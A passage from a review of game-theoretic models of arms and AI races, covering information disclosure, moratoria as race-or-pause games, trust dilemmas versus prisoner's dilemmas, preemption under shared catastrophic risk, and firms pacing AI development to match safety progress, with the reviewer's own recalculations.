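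The events that followed are harder to reconcile with the model. In 1961, the United States learned that it was well ahead. If states relax when they discover a wide gap, the build-up should have slowed, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The model leaves out possible explanations, such as contracts already signed or a wish to deter a Soviet attack. The missile race was also largely a contest to build more of a weapon that both sides already had, while the model describes a race to be first.

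South Africa's nuclear programme is an odd example of a small gap. The two hostile powers the paper refers to, the United States and the Soviet Union, were both far ahead, so South Africa could not have started a close race with either by revealing its first weapon. It had a simpler reason for secrecy, since both superpowers opposed its programme and discovery could have brought isolation or retaliation. Neighbouring states may have been unable to join a nuclear race, whatever they knew.

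A similar objection applies to the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most states that are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed out of the race, as the model predicts, but North Korea did not, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to its high enmity. That may be true, but without a separate measure of enmity, the model fits a weak state that races just as well as it fits one that holds back.

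The space race remains the best match for the model. An American attempt to launch a satellite failed in December 1957, two months after Sputnik. If haste caused that failure, it would be the kind of evidence needed to support the model. The paper mentions the failure only to show that races proceed through several tests, and does not attribute it to haste.

### Advice on disclosure and hype

Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend making capabilities public in a new field, where luck matters a great deal, so that weak competitors do not cut corners in a race they are unlikely to win. They recommend keeping capabilities private in an established field, or near the end of a race, so that close competitors do not discover how close they are. They also suggest that agreements to share technology or make payments could identify states with little chance of winning and persuade them not to race. They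 argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly revealed how few missiles it had.

In a draft paper, Emery and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. If developers can predict large gains from more computing power, small differences between the leaders may be decisive, and the draft recommends that developers obscure their performance. It favours openness if progress depends on unpredictable discoveries. It adds that random, sudden progress, which many people find alarming, may make a race safer because competitors gain less by taking risks.

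The recalculation above undermines the advice to disclose when luck matters. In the cases it covers, more luck makes the race safer under both public and private information, and private information becomes or remains the safer of the two. A state might still have good reasons to be open in a new field, such as correcting a false belief, as in the missile race, but the model does not include false beliefs about capability. The advice to keep capabilities private in a decisive race also has exceptions, because without luck, public information is safer at low μ for any enmity below 1.

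Sharing technology, unlike revealing capability, also narrows the gap between rivals. Soviet spying narrowed it too, probably advancing the Soviet bomb by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. An agreement that gives a weak state useful technology could also narrow the gap, unless that state gives up the race in return.

The warning about hype does not depend on the faulty formula. If governments overestimate how reliably effort leads to success, they will take risks that bring them little advantage. Suppose two equally capable states have an enmity of 1 and m is really 4. They should choose a safety level of 0.5. If hype convinces both that m is 10, they choose 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80% (calculated for this report). Neither state improves its chance of winning, because both cut safety by the same amount.

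Their example is the excitement about language models in 2023, which they contrast with a survey published in 2022. AI researchers in that survey gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would surpass people at all job tasks by 2060. The survey is now too old to settle whether the excitement was hype. It also asked when such AI would arrive, not how much luck will decide who builds it, and progress can be predictable or unpredictable at any speed.

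The model treats decisiveness as fixed and known to both states, although the paper suggests that future work could let it vary or let states disagree about it. If states can learn its value, that knowledge may be an information hazard. An accurate forecast that progress will follow predictably from investment would give competitors a reason to drop precautions, as may have happened when physicists worked out how much uranium a bomb required.

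## When states can only race or pause

In the models so far, a team can always take slightly fewer precautions than its rival, and safety declines through such small cuts. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint of May 2026, argue that governments deciding on a moratorium either halt development or let it continue, so their model gives each of two states only those options. A stable agreement then becomes possible in cases where a model with a sliding scale of safety predicts a race.

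### Two policies and four situations

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. The surveys concern the risk from advanced AI as a whole, but the model's results also depend on how much of that risk a pause would remove. The model assumes that a pause removes all of it.

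The word "pause" is slightly misleading, because a state that pauses can still win. If both pause, one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence, and the other loses. Pausing is closer to developing with complete precautions than to a ban.

As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm from losing control. The chance of winning follows the same formula as in the model with luck, with σ equal to 1/m, where m is decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 means a decisiveness of 10. σ measures how much luck affects which side builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their model one side always builds it.

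If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has an even chance of a safe win and can expect 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time and can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls to 0.5 when C reaches 1.59. Above that value, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses.

Against a racing rival, a state that pauses wins only 18% of the time. When it loses, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, so it can expect 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C. If it races too, it can expect 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing becomes the better choice only when C reaches 8.86, because a state's caution prevents a catastrophe only if that state wins, and a pausing state seldom does.

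The table gives these thresholds for other values (calculated for this report from the preprint's formulas, for equally capable states):

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C at which to pause if the rival pauses | C at which to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations by which outcomes are stable:

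- In Preemption, both states race. With the values in the first row, this happens when C is below 1.59.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. This covers values of C from 1.59 to 8.86.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause. This happens when C is above 8.86.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind it races. This happens only if one state is well ahead.

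Suppose one state leads by 0.2, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Subversion then occurs when C is between 1.35 and 3.56. The leader prefers to be safe because it is likely enough to win anyway, and it still wins 62% of the time. The weaker state races because it would otherwise have little chance of winning. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced (calculated for this report).

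*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, explains the model to a general audience. It says that people who think a moratorium is against a state's interests assume the harm from losing control would be smaller than the value of supremacy. This simplification is useful but does not quite match the model's thresholds. With σ at 0.2, a mutual pause is stable even if the harm from a catastrophe is only 0.76 times the value of a win. The essay also describes pausing as rational once the expected payoff of racing turns negative. But with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing alone stops being worthwhile when its expected payoff is still 0.5, and that payoff turns negative only when C exceeds 5.67.

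The essay infers from investment and competitive rhetoric that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs, and it does not claim that they have reached the threshold.

### What the yes-or-no choice changes

As explained earlier, a C above 1 is simply a case of low enmity. W and C affect the states' choices only through the ratio e = W/(1 + C). Writing r for the risk from racing, here 0.15, the conditions for two equally capable states become (derived for this report)

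pause if the rival pauses: e ≤ 2r/(1 − exp(−r/σ))

pause if the rival races: e ≤ 2r/((1 − r) × (exp(r/σ) − 1))

When σ is 0.1, these thresholds are enmities of 0.39 and 0.10, whether W is 1 or 0.7, so the first and third rows of the table show the same two thresholds on different scales. Increasing σ to 0.2 raises the thresholds to 0.57 and 0.32.

The yes-or-no choice makes a larger difference. As r becomes very small, so that racing means only a tiny cut in precautions, both thresholds approach 2σ, or 0.2 in the main example. Equally capable states that can choose any safety level take complete precautions up to this same level of enmity. The Trust situation disappears as the two thresholds meet. It exists in this model because a state has to give up either a substantial amount of safety or none.

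At an enmity of 0.3 (W = 1 and C = 2.33), each state can expect a payoff of 0.850 on the enmity scale if both pause, and a state that races alone can expect 0.823, so neither wants to break the agreement by racing. But a state that could secretly cut its safety level from 1 to 0.95 could expect 0.856. Once both can make secret cuts, they end up at a safety level of 0.67 and a 33% risk of catastrophe, more than twice the risk if both race in the yes-or-no model (calculated for this report).

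This supports agreements with a clear line that a state either crosses or does not. A promise to develop AI carefully invites small violations, each of which benefits the violator. A ban on an activity may be easier to keep if any breach has to be large. Whether a real moratorium would work like this depends on how its terms define the forbidden activity, which the model does not include. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a state continues development but puts more effort into safety, though they expect this to be rational only under very specific circumstances.

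### Not knowing who is ahead

Both states in the model know the size of the capability gap between them. Citing the 2013 result on information, Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a moratorium would be stable in more cases if states were less sure of the gap, but they do not test this.

A simple case supports them. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, but neither knows which. A mutual pause is then stable if C is at least 0.72. If both learn who is ahead, C must be at least 3.56, because the weaker state now knows that it will probably lose unless it races. With C at 3, revealing the gap would therefore break a moratorium that could hold if neither state knew who was ahead (calculated for this report). The 2013 model has the same kind of information hazard, but this one example does not show that the hazard exists for other gaps or for states that have private information.

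### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem

The Trust situation is an example of what political scientists call a trust dilemma and others call a stag hunt or a coordination game. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, and each does better to race if the other races. But in a trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it is sure that its rival will, and the difficulty is being sure. In a prisoner's dilemma it should race even then, so a promise of restraint is not believable without some penalty for breaking it.

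The small game in the first section was a prisoner's dilemma when haste ended in disaster one time in five, and a trust dilemma when it did so three times in five. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, derives the condition that separates these two games when two countries are equal. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates and gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for catastrophic risks such as losing control of the system or a war.

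Two countries that choose the same pace each have an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance from 0.5 to 1 − x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a coordination game if the left side is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 2. Mutual restraint is then stable if the cost is above 2 and breaks down if it is below (numbers invented for illustration). Despite the report's title, its model allows both games.

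In this model, accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer c even if the careful one wins, so the other can't avoid it by pausing. The model therefore has no equivalent of Safe Harmony, where fear of catastrophe is enough to make a state pause alone. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this result could change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one, as seems likely.

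These models also assume that both countries have the same beliefs about costs and benefits. If one thinks that c is 3 and the other thinks it is 1, the second will accelerate whatever the first does. The first, if it knows this, will accelerate too. One unworried government is then enough to cause a race, so persuading only the other government to worry has no effect (derived for this report).

### Beliefs about when AGI will arrive

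In a second version of the RAND model, countries choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives. There is a probability p in each period that it does not arrive, and both then receive some return from their ordinary AI work. Mutual restraint is stable if

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < N − F

where N is the return when both work at the normal pace, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. (The letter N replaces a C in the report.)

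Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when p is high, that is, when AGI is probably far off. This is correct when the race would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. With the numbers above and a cost of 1, N has to exceed F by more than 1 if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each period, but by only 0.11 if the chance is 10%.

With a cost of 3, the effect reverses. The danger of AGI now favours restraint, so only the extra return from accelerating could tempt a country to break the agreement. Restraint survives an extra return of up to 1 if AGI has an even chance of arriving each period, but only up to 0.11 if the chance is one in ten (calculated for this report). Two governments that fear AGI may therefore find restraint easier to sustain if they think it is close. If they think it is distant, the ordinary profits from faster AI development matter more. (The RAND report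 also studies strategies that respond to what a rival did earlier, which belong with models of races over time.)

### The argument from survival

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the premise, held by supporters of racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, racing creates three dangers. A rival might attack the project before it is finished, because a completed system would threaten the rival's survival. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. Even a system under control would give a few people enough power over their own country to end its democracy.

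The first two dangers are not conclusive by themselves, because a decisive advantage also increases the prize. In the RAND model, it raises both A − B and c, and c does not necessarily rise more.

The argument depends more on a second assumption, that states seek security above all. Katzke and Futerman treat both being at an adversary's mercy and human extinction as worst cases. A state with these preferences does not value dominance for its own sake. If its rival holds back, the state is already secure, and building superintelligence can only put that security at risk. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint if there is any risk at all.

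These states have an enmity of 1, since a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. That is the most dangerous level considered in the 2013 model. The same level allows restraint here because restraint means that nobody builds the AI, whereas in the 2013 model somebody always wins. The two games therefore differ in whether a state wants to win or only wants to avoid losing, and in whether restraint stops the race or only makes it more careful.

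### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 each if both states cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their explanation only if one reads the second state's payoff first.) They point out that a state can cooperate without complete confidence in its rival, and conclude that verification could be "far from perfect". With these payoffs, a state would cooperate only if it thought the chance of its rival cooperating was at least one in nine, or about 11% (calculated for this report).

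That figure depends on an extreme risk. Suppose a state gets 10 if it remains secure and 0 if its rival dominates it or a catastrophe occurs, and the winner's project ends in catastrophe with probability r. Equal states that both race can each expect 5(1 − r), and one that races alone can expect 10(1 − r). The payoffs in the table correspond to r = 0.8. In general, a state should cooperate if its confidence in the rival is at least

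(1 − r)/(1 + r)

which is 54% when r is 30% and 82% when r is 10% (derived for this report).

Their own example of a state that chooses to race illustrates the same point. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. Since 10% is less than 20%, the United States goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident in Chinese restraint.

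The model of Roussel and colleagues gives similar results. If the states are equally capable, W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause. That minimum falls to 48% when C is 3 and 20% when C is 5 (all three figures were calculated for this report). When C is just above the threshold of 1.59, the state must be nearly certain that its rival will pause. A trust dilemma close to this threshold may therefore be almost as hard to resolve in practice as a prisoner's dilemma.

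### The dispute in 2026

A forum post from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, presents the case against the usual label in a simpler model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and both get 0. A side that builds a safe one takes something from the other, so winning is worth as much as losing costs. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and doom −9, and that whoever builds first causes doom with probability r. A side that builds alone can expect

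(1 − r) × 1 + r × (−9) = 1 − 10r

This is negative when r is above 10%, and mutual restraint is then stable. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%. The post notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. It concludes that, at least as far as the game theory goes, cooperation with China should be possible by the companies' own estimates.

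A commenter objects that winning may be worth far more to the people who decide. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. Valuing winning this highly would raise the level of risk at which restraint becomes stable. The objection is fair for any model that treats a country or company as one person.

The strongest reply is that a country may be unable to recover if trust fails. The post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so each side can deter the other. He argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, and that a side that discovers a secret project too late cannot retaliate. The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a treaty would be very unstable in a close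 race because a country only months behind might never catch up.

According to the post, the harm from losing has no effect on which game the sides are playing. This is true in its model, because a side deciding whether to build alone compares winning and doom with the status quo, not with losing. But the harm from losing does affect how much trust restraint requires. If doom has a payoff of −9 and a 20% chance of happening, and losing has a payoff of −1, a side should hold back if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as doom, which raises enmity from 0.2 to 1, the required confidence rises to 80% (calculated for this report). Greater enmity does not turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma here, but it makes the dilemma much harder to resolve.

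Ash's reply is therefore a good argument that cooperation needs strong verification, but a weaker argument that cooperation is impossible. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a project on this scale would need enormous data centres that other countries could see, and because whistleblowers and outside auditors could help. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less encouraging in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They note that nobody can count AI as one counts planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not what its computers are training.

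### Changing the rival's choice

*Against racing to AGI* rejects the prisoner's dilemma by changing two payoffs. In a racing supporter's view, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone yields more than mutual restraint. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the first to build AGI may not gain a decisive advantage. Rivals might, for example, steal or sabotage the system, or stay close enough behind to resist.

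Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint. A side that is certain its rival will hold back has no reason to race, but the slightest doubt makes racing the better choice. The two authors ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, but the tie is part of that order. Their case would be stronger if extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, a possibility they set aside. If this lowered the value of racing alone to 2.5, a side would need to be 67% confident that its rival will hold back before it had reason to do the same (calculated for this report).

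Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race against an opponent that will race whatever happens, a case they consider unrealistic. They discuss deterrence as one way to influence an opponent. Under a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. If the threat worked, it would lower the payoff from racing alone and could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would work for long, since better algorithms and hardware would eventually make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. They also warn that mistaken suspicions could lead to a missile strike.

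*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, treats sabotage as part of the problem. In its first model, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. The possibility of decisive new weapons and pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome. Cooperation can become possible only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate as development continues. Sabotage can thus support an agreement if states use it only in response to breaches, but it destroys cooperation if each side gains by using it first.

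## Races that unfold over time

In the 2013 model, every team chooses its precautions once and the race ends. Real competitors can overtake one another, wait until they understand a technology better, or slow down to see whether a rival does the same. In models that allow for this, enmity and a narrow gap between competitors sometimes have the opposite effects.

### When the side that is behind gambles

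The draft by Stafford and colleagues describes two states competing to be first to use a risky new technology successfully. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. At the start of each period, both states see both levels, then simultaneously choose whether to wait or use the technology, and which version to use. More knowledge lets a state use a more powerful version, or use a weak version more safely. An attempt can bring victory, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If the race continues, each state has some chance of moving up a level, and at level 3 it can win without risk.

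A team receives 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. Adding 1 to each value gives the payoffs in the 2013 model, so e measures enmity here too.

Suppose that a laggard at level 1 will certainly lose unless it tries the weak version now. The attempt settles the race with probability q, which includes a probability r of disaster, so it brings victory with probability q − r. On the enmity scale, the attempt is worth (q − r) + (1 − q)(1 − e), and waiting is worth 1 − e. The laggard therefore gambles if

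e × q > r

Two states tied at level 2 have less reason to hurry, because each has an even chance of winning if both wait. They can also use the weak version at a lower risk, r′. By the same reasoning, they start using it only if e × q is above 2r′. (The first condition is a simplification made for this report. The second matches the draft's threshold.)

The table gives the overall risk of disaster for values close to one of the draft's examples. The weak version settles the race in 14% of attempts. It causes a disaster in 11% of attempts by a state at level 1 and in 1% by a state at level 2. A state at level 2 can also use a powerful version, which settles the race 25% of the time and causes a disaster 11% of the time. Each state has a 1% chance per period of learning more. (The risks were calculated for this report.)

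| Enmity (e) | One state behind | Both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

At low enmity, both states wait for the safe version. At moderate enmity, the laggard holds back, and the risk rises when it catches up because two states are then making attempts. At an enmity of about 0.8, the laggard begins to gamble. Catching up then makes the race much safer, because the former laggard can try the same version at a fraction of the risk.

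A narrower gap can make the race safer in this model, though it never does in the 2013 model with public information, because the laggard here catches up by learning, and what it learns also makes the technology safer to use. If it caught up by stealing a powerful design it did not understand, this benefit would disappear. If the laggard's weak version almost never works, q is small and the laggard waits rather than gambling, even at high enmity.

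Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should therefore help a desperate laggard catch up, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against applying the result too generally. Either policy leaves the race in a dangerous state if it only partly succeeds, and an outsider would have to know e, q and r to choose between them.

### Safer technology, more risk

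In the same model, better safety engineering can make a disaster more likely. Economists call this risk compensation. People take more risks when each risk becomes less dangerous, as a driver might go faster in a car with better brakes.

In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful available version carries a risk of more than about 20%, neither state uses the technology while the gap lasts, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. If that risk is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage. Reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% therefore raises the overall risk of disaster from about 4% to 17%. Further reductions lower the overall risk, but it is about 5% even when the version's own risk is 5%, the lowest value in the example. All overall risks here were calculated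 for this report.

The 2013 model has no such jump. If safety precautions slow teams less, μ is larger, which never increases the risk. In Gan's model, extra haste offsets only part of the gain in safety. The reversal here comes partly from the small number of versions. A slight improvement can move both states from a cautious version to a much more dangerous one because no intermediate version is available.

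In the draft's results, enmity never reduces the risk, but it changes the value of safety research. Bitter rivals already use the most dangerous version of the technology, so making it safer reduces the harm without tempting them further. Moderate rivals may be holding back only because the technology is dangerous, so making it safer could tempt them to use it. Safety research therefore does the most good among enemies, and among friendlier competitors it may need to come with some limit on use.

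### Paying a laggard with knowledge

In a related draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race by sharing discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

In each period, two states choose at the same time whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Both see the results, and the one with more knowledge then decides how much to share. Each discovery is profitable, especially for a state that has it alone, but the states do not know in advance whether it will be the breakthrough to transformative AI. After the breakthrough, the winner benefits in every later period and the loser is harmed.

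Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

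The pact holds only if both sides prefer it to a race. In the main example, the breakthrough gives the winner a payoff of 1 per period and the loser −4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. The pact therefore holds only when the laggard is two discoveries behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

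It arises only for some sets of payoffs. If ordinary discoveries bring little profit, a laggard far enough behind drops out anyway. If they bring large profits, it does not arise at any gap, because each side wants to profit from its own research.

Accidents do not end this game, so the enmity formula does not apply directly. The closest equivalent is the difference between winning and losing, and a larger difference can make the pact possible. If the penalty for losing is only 1 per period instead of 4, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would accept it, but the leader would not, because the penalty is too small to justify giving something up for certainty. Higher enmity only makes teams less careful in the 2013 model, but here it can also give a leader a reason to bargain.

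Cash would be simpler to transfer, but sharing knowledge can sustain a deal where cash fails. A leader that pays in cash keeps its discoveries, so the gap grows. Once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this resumes racing earlier, the leader foresees that too, and the deal may never start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks the deal.

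The pact can also survive some secrecy. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but the pact still holds for some parameter values, for example if the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are very harmful, because cheating then has large drawbacks and is unlikely to benefit the laggard. In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. An unlucky leader may have nothing to share on the due date, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is withholding a discovery.

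The historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose first US-Soviet draft only restricted the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final text promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

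This is decent evidence that states will sign such a bargain, but weaker evidence that the bargain worked, because security guarantees from allies also discouraged proliferation, and Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. The same worry is stronger for AI, because nobody knows which ordinary AI discoveries would help a laggard build transformative AI, whereas a state with a reactor design still needs to do more work to build a bomb.

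### A catastrophe that drops out of the decision

In all the models so far, fear of a disaster can help restrain a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no such effect. The paper models preemption, in which a player acts early to stop a rival from acting first.

Two players can each deploy AGI at any time, and the first to do so ends the game. AGI has a value V, which changes randomly, and deploying costs I. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research and is the same for both players. The second player gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. A catastrophe costs each player C. (He uses the letter D.) Their expected payoffs are

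first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)C − I

the other: SπV − (1 − π)C

Tan assumes that a player deploys as soon as going first is better than going second. The term (1 − π)C appears in both lines and cancels, which leaves

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe has dropped out, but it still affects whether deployment is worthwhile at all, which requires the first payoff to be positive. Tan calls the region between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

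With the illustrative values S = 0, π = 0.8, I = 10 and C = 100, a player prefers deploying first to letting the rival do so once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worth its cost and risk only when V exceeds 37.5. If V is 20, deploying first is worth −14 and letting the rival do so is worth −20. Doubling C to 200 leaves the first threshold at 12.5 but raises the second to 62.5, which widens the range of V between them.

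Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, would not by itself slow the race and might even speed it up. If a player believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, a larger C gives it a stronger reason to deploy first, an effect Tan calls the saviour premium.

### Which assumption drives the result

In the 2013 model, a disaster also strikes everyone and somebody always wins, yet fear of disaster lowers enmity and makes teams more careful. If we leave out I and set S to zero, Tan's payoffs convert to an enmity of V/(V + C), which is 0.17 in the example and 0.09 after C doubles. With no information and μ = 1, two teams at either level of enmity would take complete precautions.

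The models differ in what a player must do to get ahead. In the 2013 model, a team overtakes its rival by cutting its own safety, so it weighs a better chance of winning against a more dangerous AI. In Tan's model, the AI is equally safe whoever deploys it. For this report, we checked that this difference is the cause by changing this assumption in each model.

If the safety level in the 2013 model is fixed at some s that no team can alter, winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s. Every team therefore wants to win as long as e is above zero, and its fear of a disaster no longer affects its choice, as in Tan's model.

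Then let haste matter in Tan's model. Suppose that a player can go first only by rushing, so that its AI would be safe with probability 0.7, while its rival's would be safe with probability 0.8. At V = 20 and I = 10, going first is better by

0.7 × 20 − 10 − 0.1 × C = 4 − 0.1C

This is negative once C exceeds 40, so a player who would lose 100 in a catastrophe would now rather let its rival deploy. The cancellation therefore depends on assuming that a player who preempts deploys an AI at least as safe as its rival's would be, which is hard to defend in a race where precautions take time.

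Tan's conclusion also depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the player does not. If neither deploys, both keep what they have, which is worth 0. At V = 20, this is better than deploying first, which is worth −14. If V can never reach 37.5, the threshold at which deployment becomes worthwhile, mutual waiting is an equilibrium. A larger C makes this more likely by raising the threshold. But if both players expect V to pass 37.5, each expects the other to deploy there. Each would then rather deploy slightly earlier, and repeating this reasoning moves deployment back step by step towards V = 12.5 (this report's own argument, which holds π fixed).

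Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing his model from the RAND report's prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma concerns whether a race begins, while his model concerns a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. His discussion of monitoring allows for exceptions. A player that can confirm its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time can ignore the threat and wait until deployment is worthwhile. Monitoring may have the opposite effect near the end of the race, when a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

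Tan's remedies break the symmetry between the two payoffs. A penalty that only the deploying player pays does not cancel out. To make that player as cautious as someone who counted the harm to both, the penalty would have to be 2C, which Tan admits is more than anyone could post as security. Sharing the prize also works, and in the example the second player would have to receive 40% of it.

Other economists' models produce races with a negative expected payoff without relying on preemption. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Polborn (2025) lets players value the prize differently, which amounts to different levels of enmity if their other payoffs are the same. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of risky activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels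 are possible, so calming the others would achieve nothing. Adding players reduces recklessness in this model, whereas it usually increases the danger in the 2013 model.

### A leader that waits

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In "Cooperating against Catastrophe", Fudenberg and Koh examine when two profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily.

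At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at which its capability grows. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below 1 and outside the firms' control. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. During that time it can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. In the basic version, each firm sees its rival's capability and the state of safety knowledge.

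A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at the smaller rate β. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β. If both limit their capability growth to the pace of safety, g, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without risk. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth, and the firms prefer to race if the risk of disaster per unit of time is lower than this.

Even if both firms prefer pacing, the proposed strategy must specify what they do when one is ahead. The follower races at full speed. The leader may continue for a while, but it then waits for the follower to catch up, either by pausing or, if it is level with safety, by advancing only as fast as safety does. Then both advance together at speed g. The leader gives up its advantage because the follower will join it in holding back, and the leader's waiting gives the follower a reason to hurry.

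Slowing down gains a firm much less when its rival always races. In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing has an expected payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it never slows. The leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up when its rival does not slow with it.

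These two values separate three cases. The table, calculated for this report from the paper's formulas, shows these cases for α = 2 and β = 1, assuming the risk stays constant once capability has passed safety.

| Speed of safety (g) | Firms cannot sustain pacing if the risk is below | Perpetual racing is not an equilibrium if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
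| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Between the two values, both pacing and racing are equilibria, much as in a trust dilemma. Faster safety progress lowers both values. At a risk of 0.3, the firms race if g is 0.5, may pace or race if it is 0.8, and have no racing equilibrium if it is 0.9. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which should tempt the firms to race, but it reduces the extra growth from racing by more than it reduces the danger.

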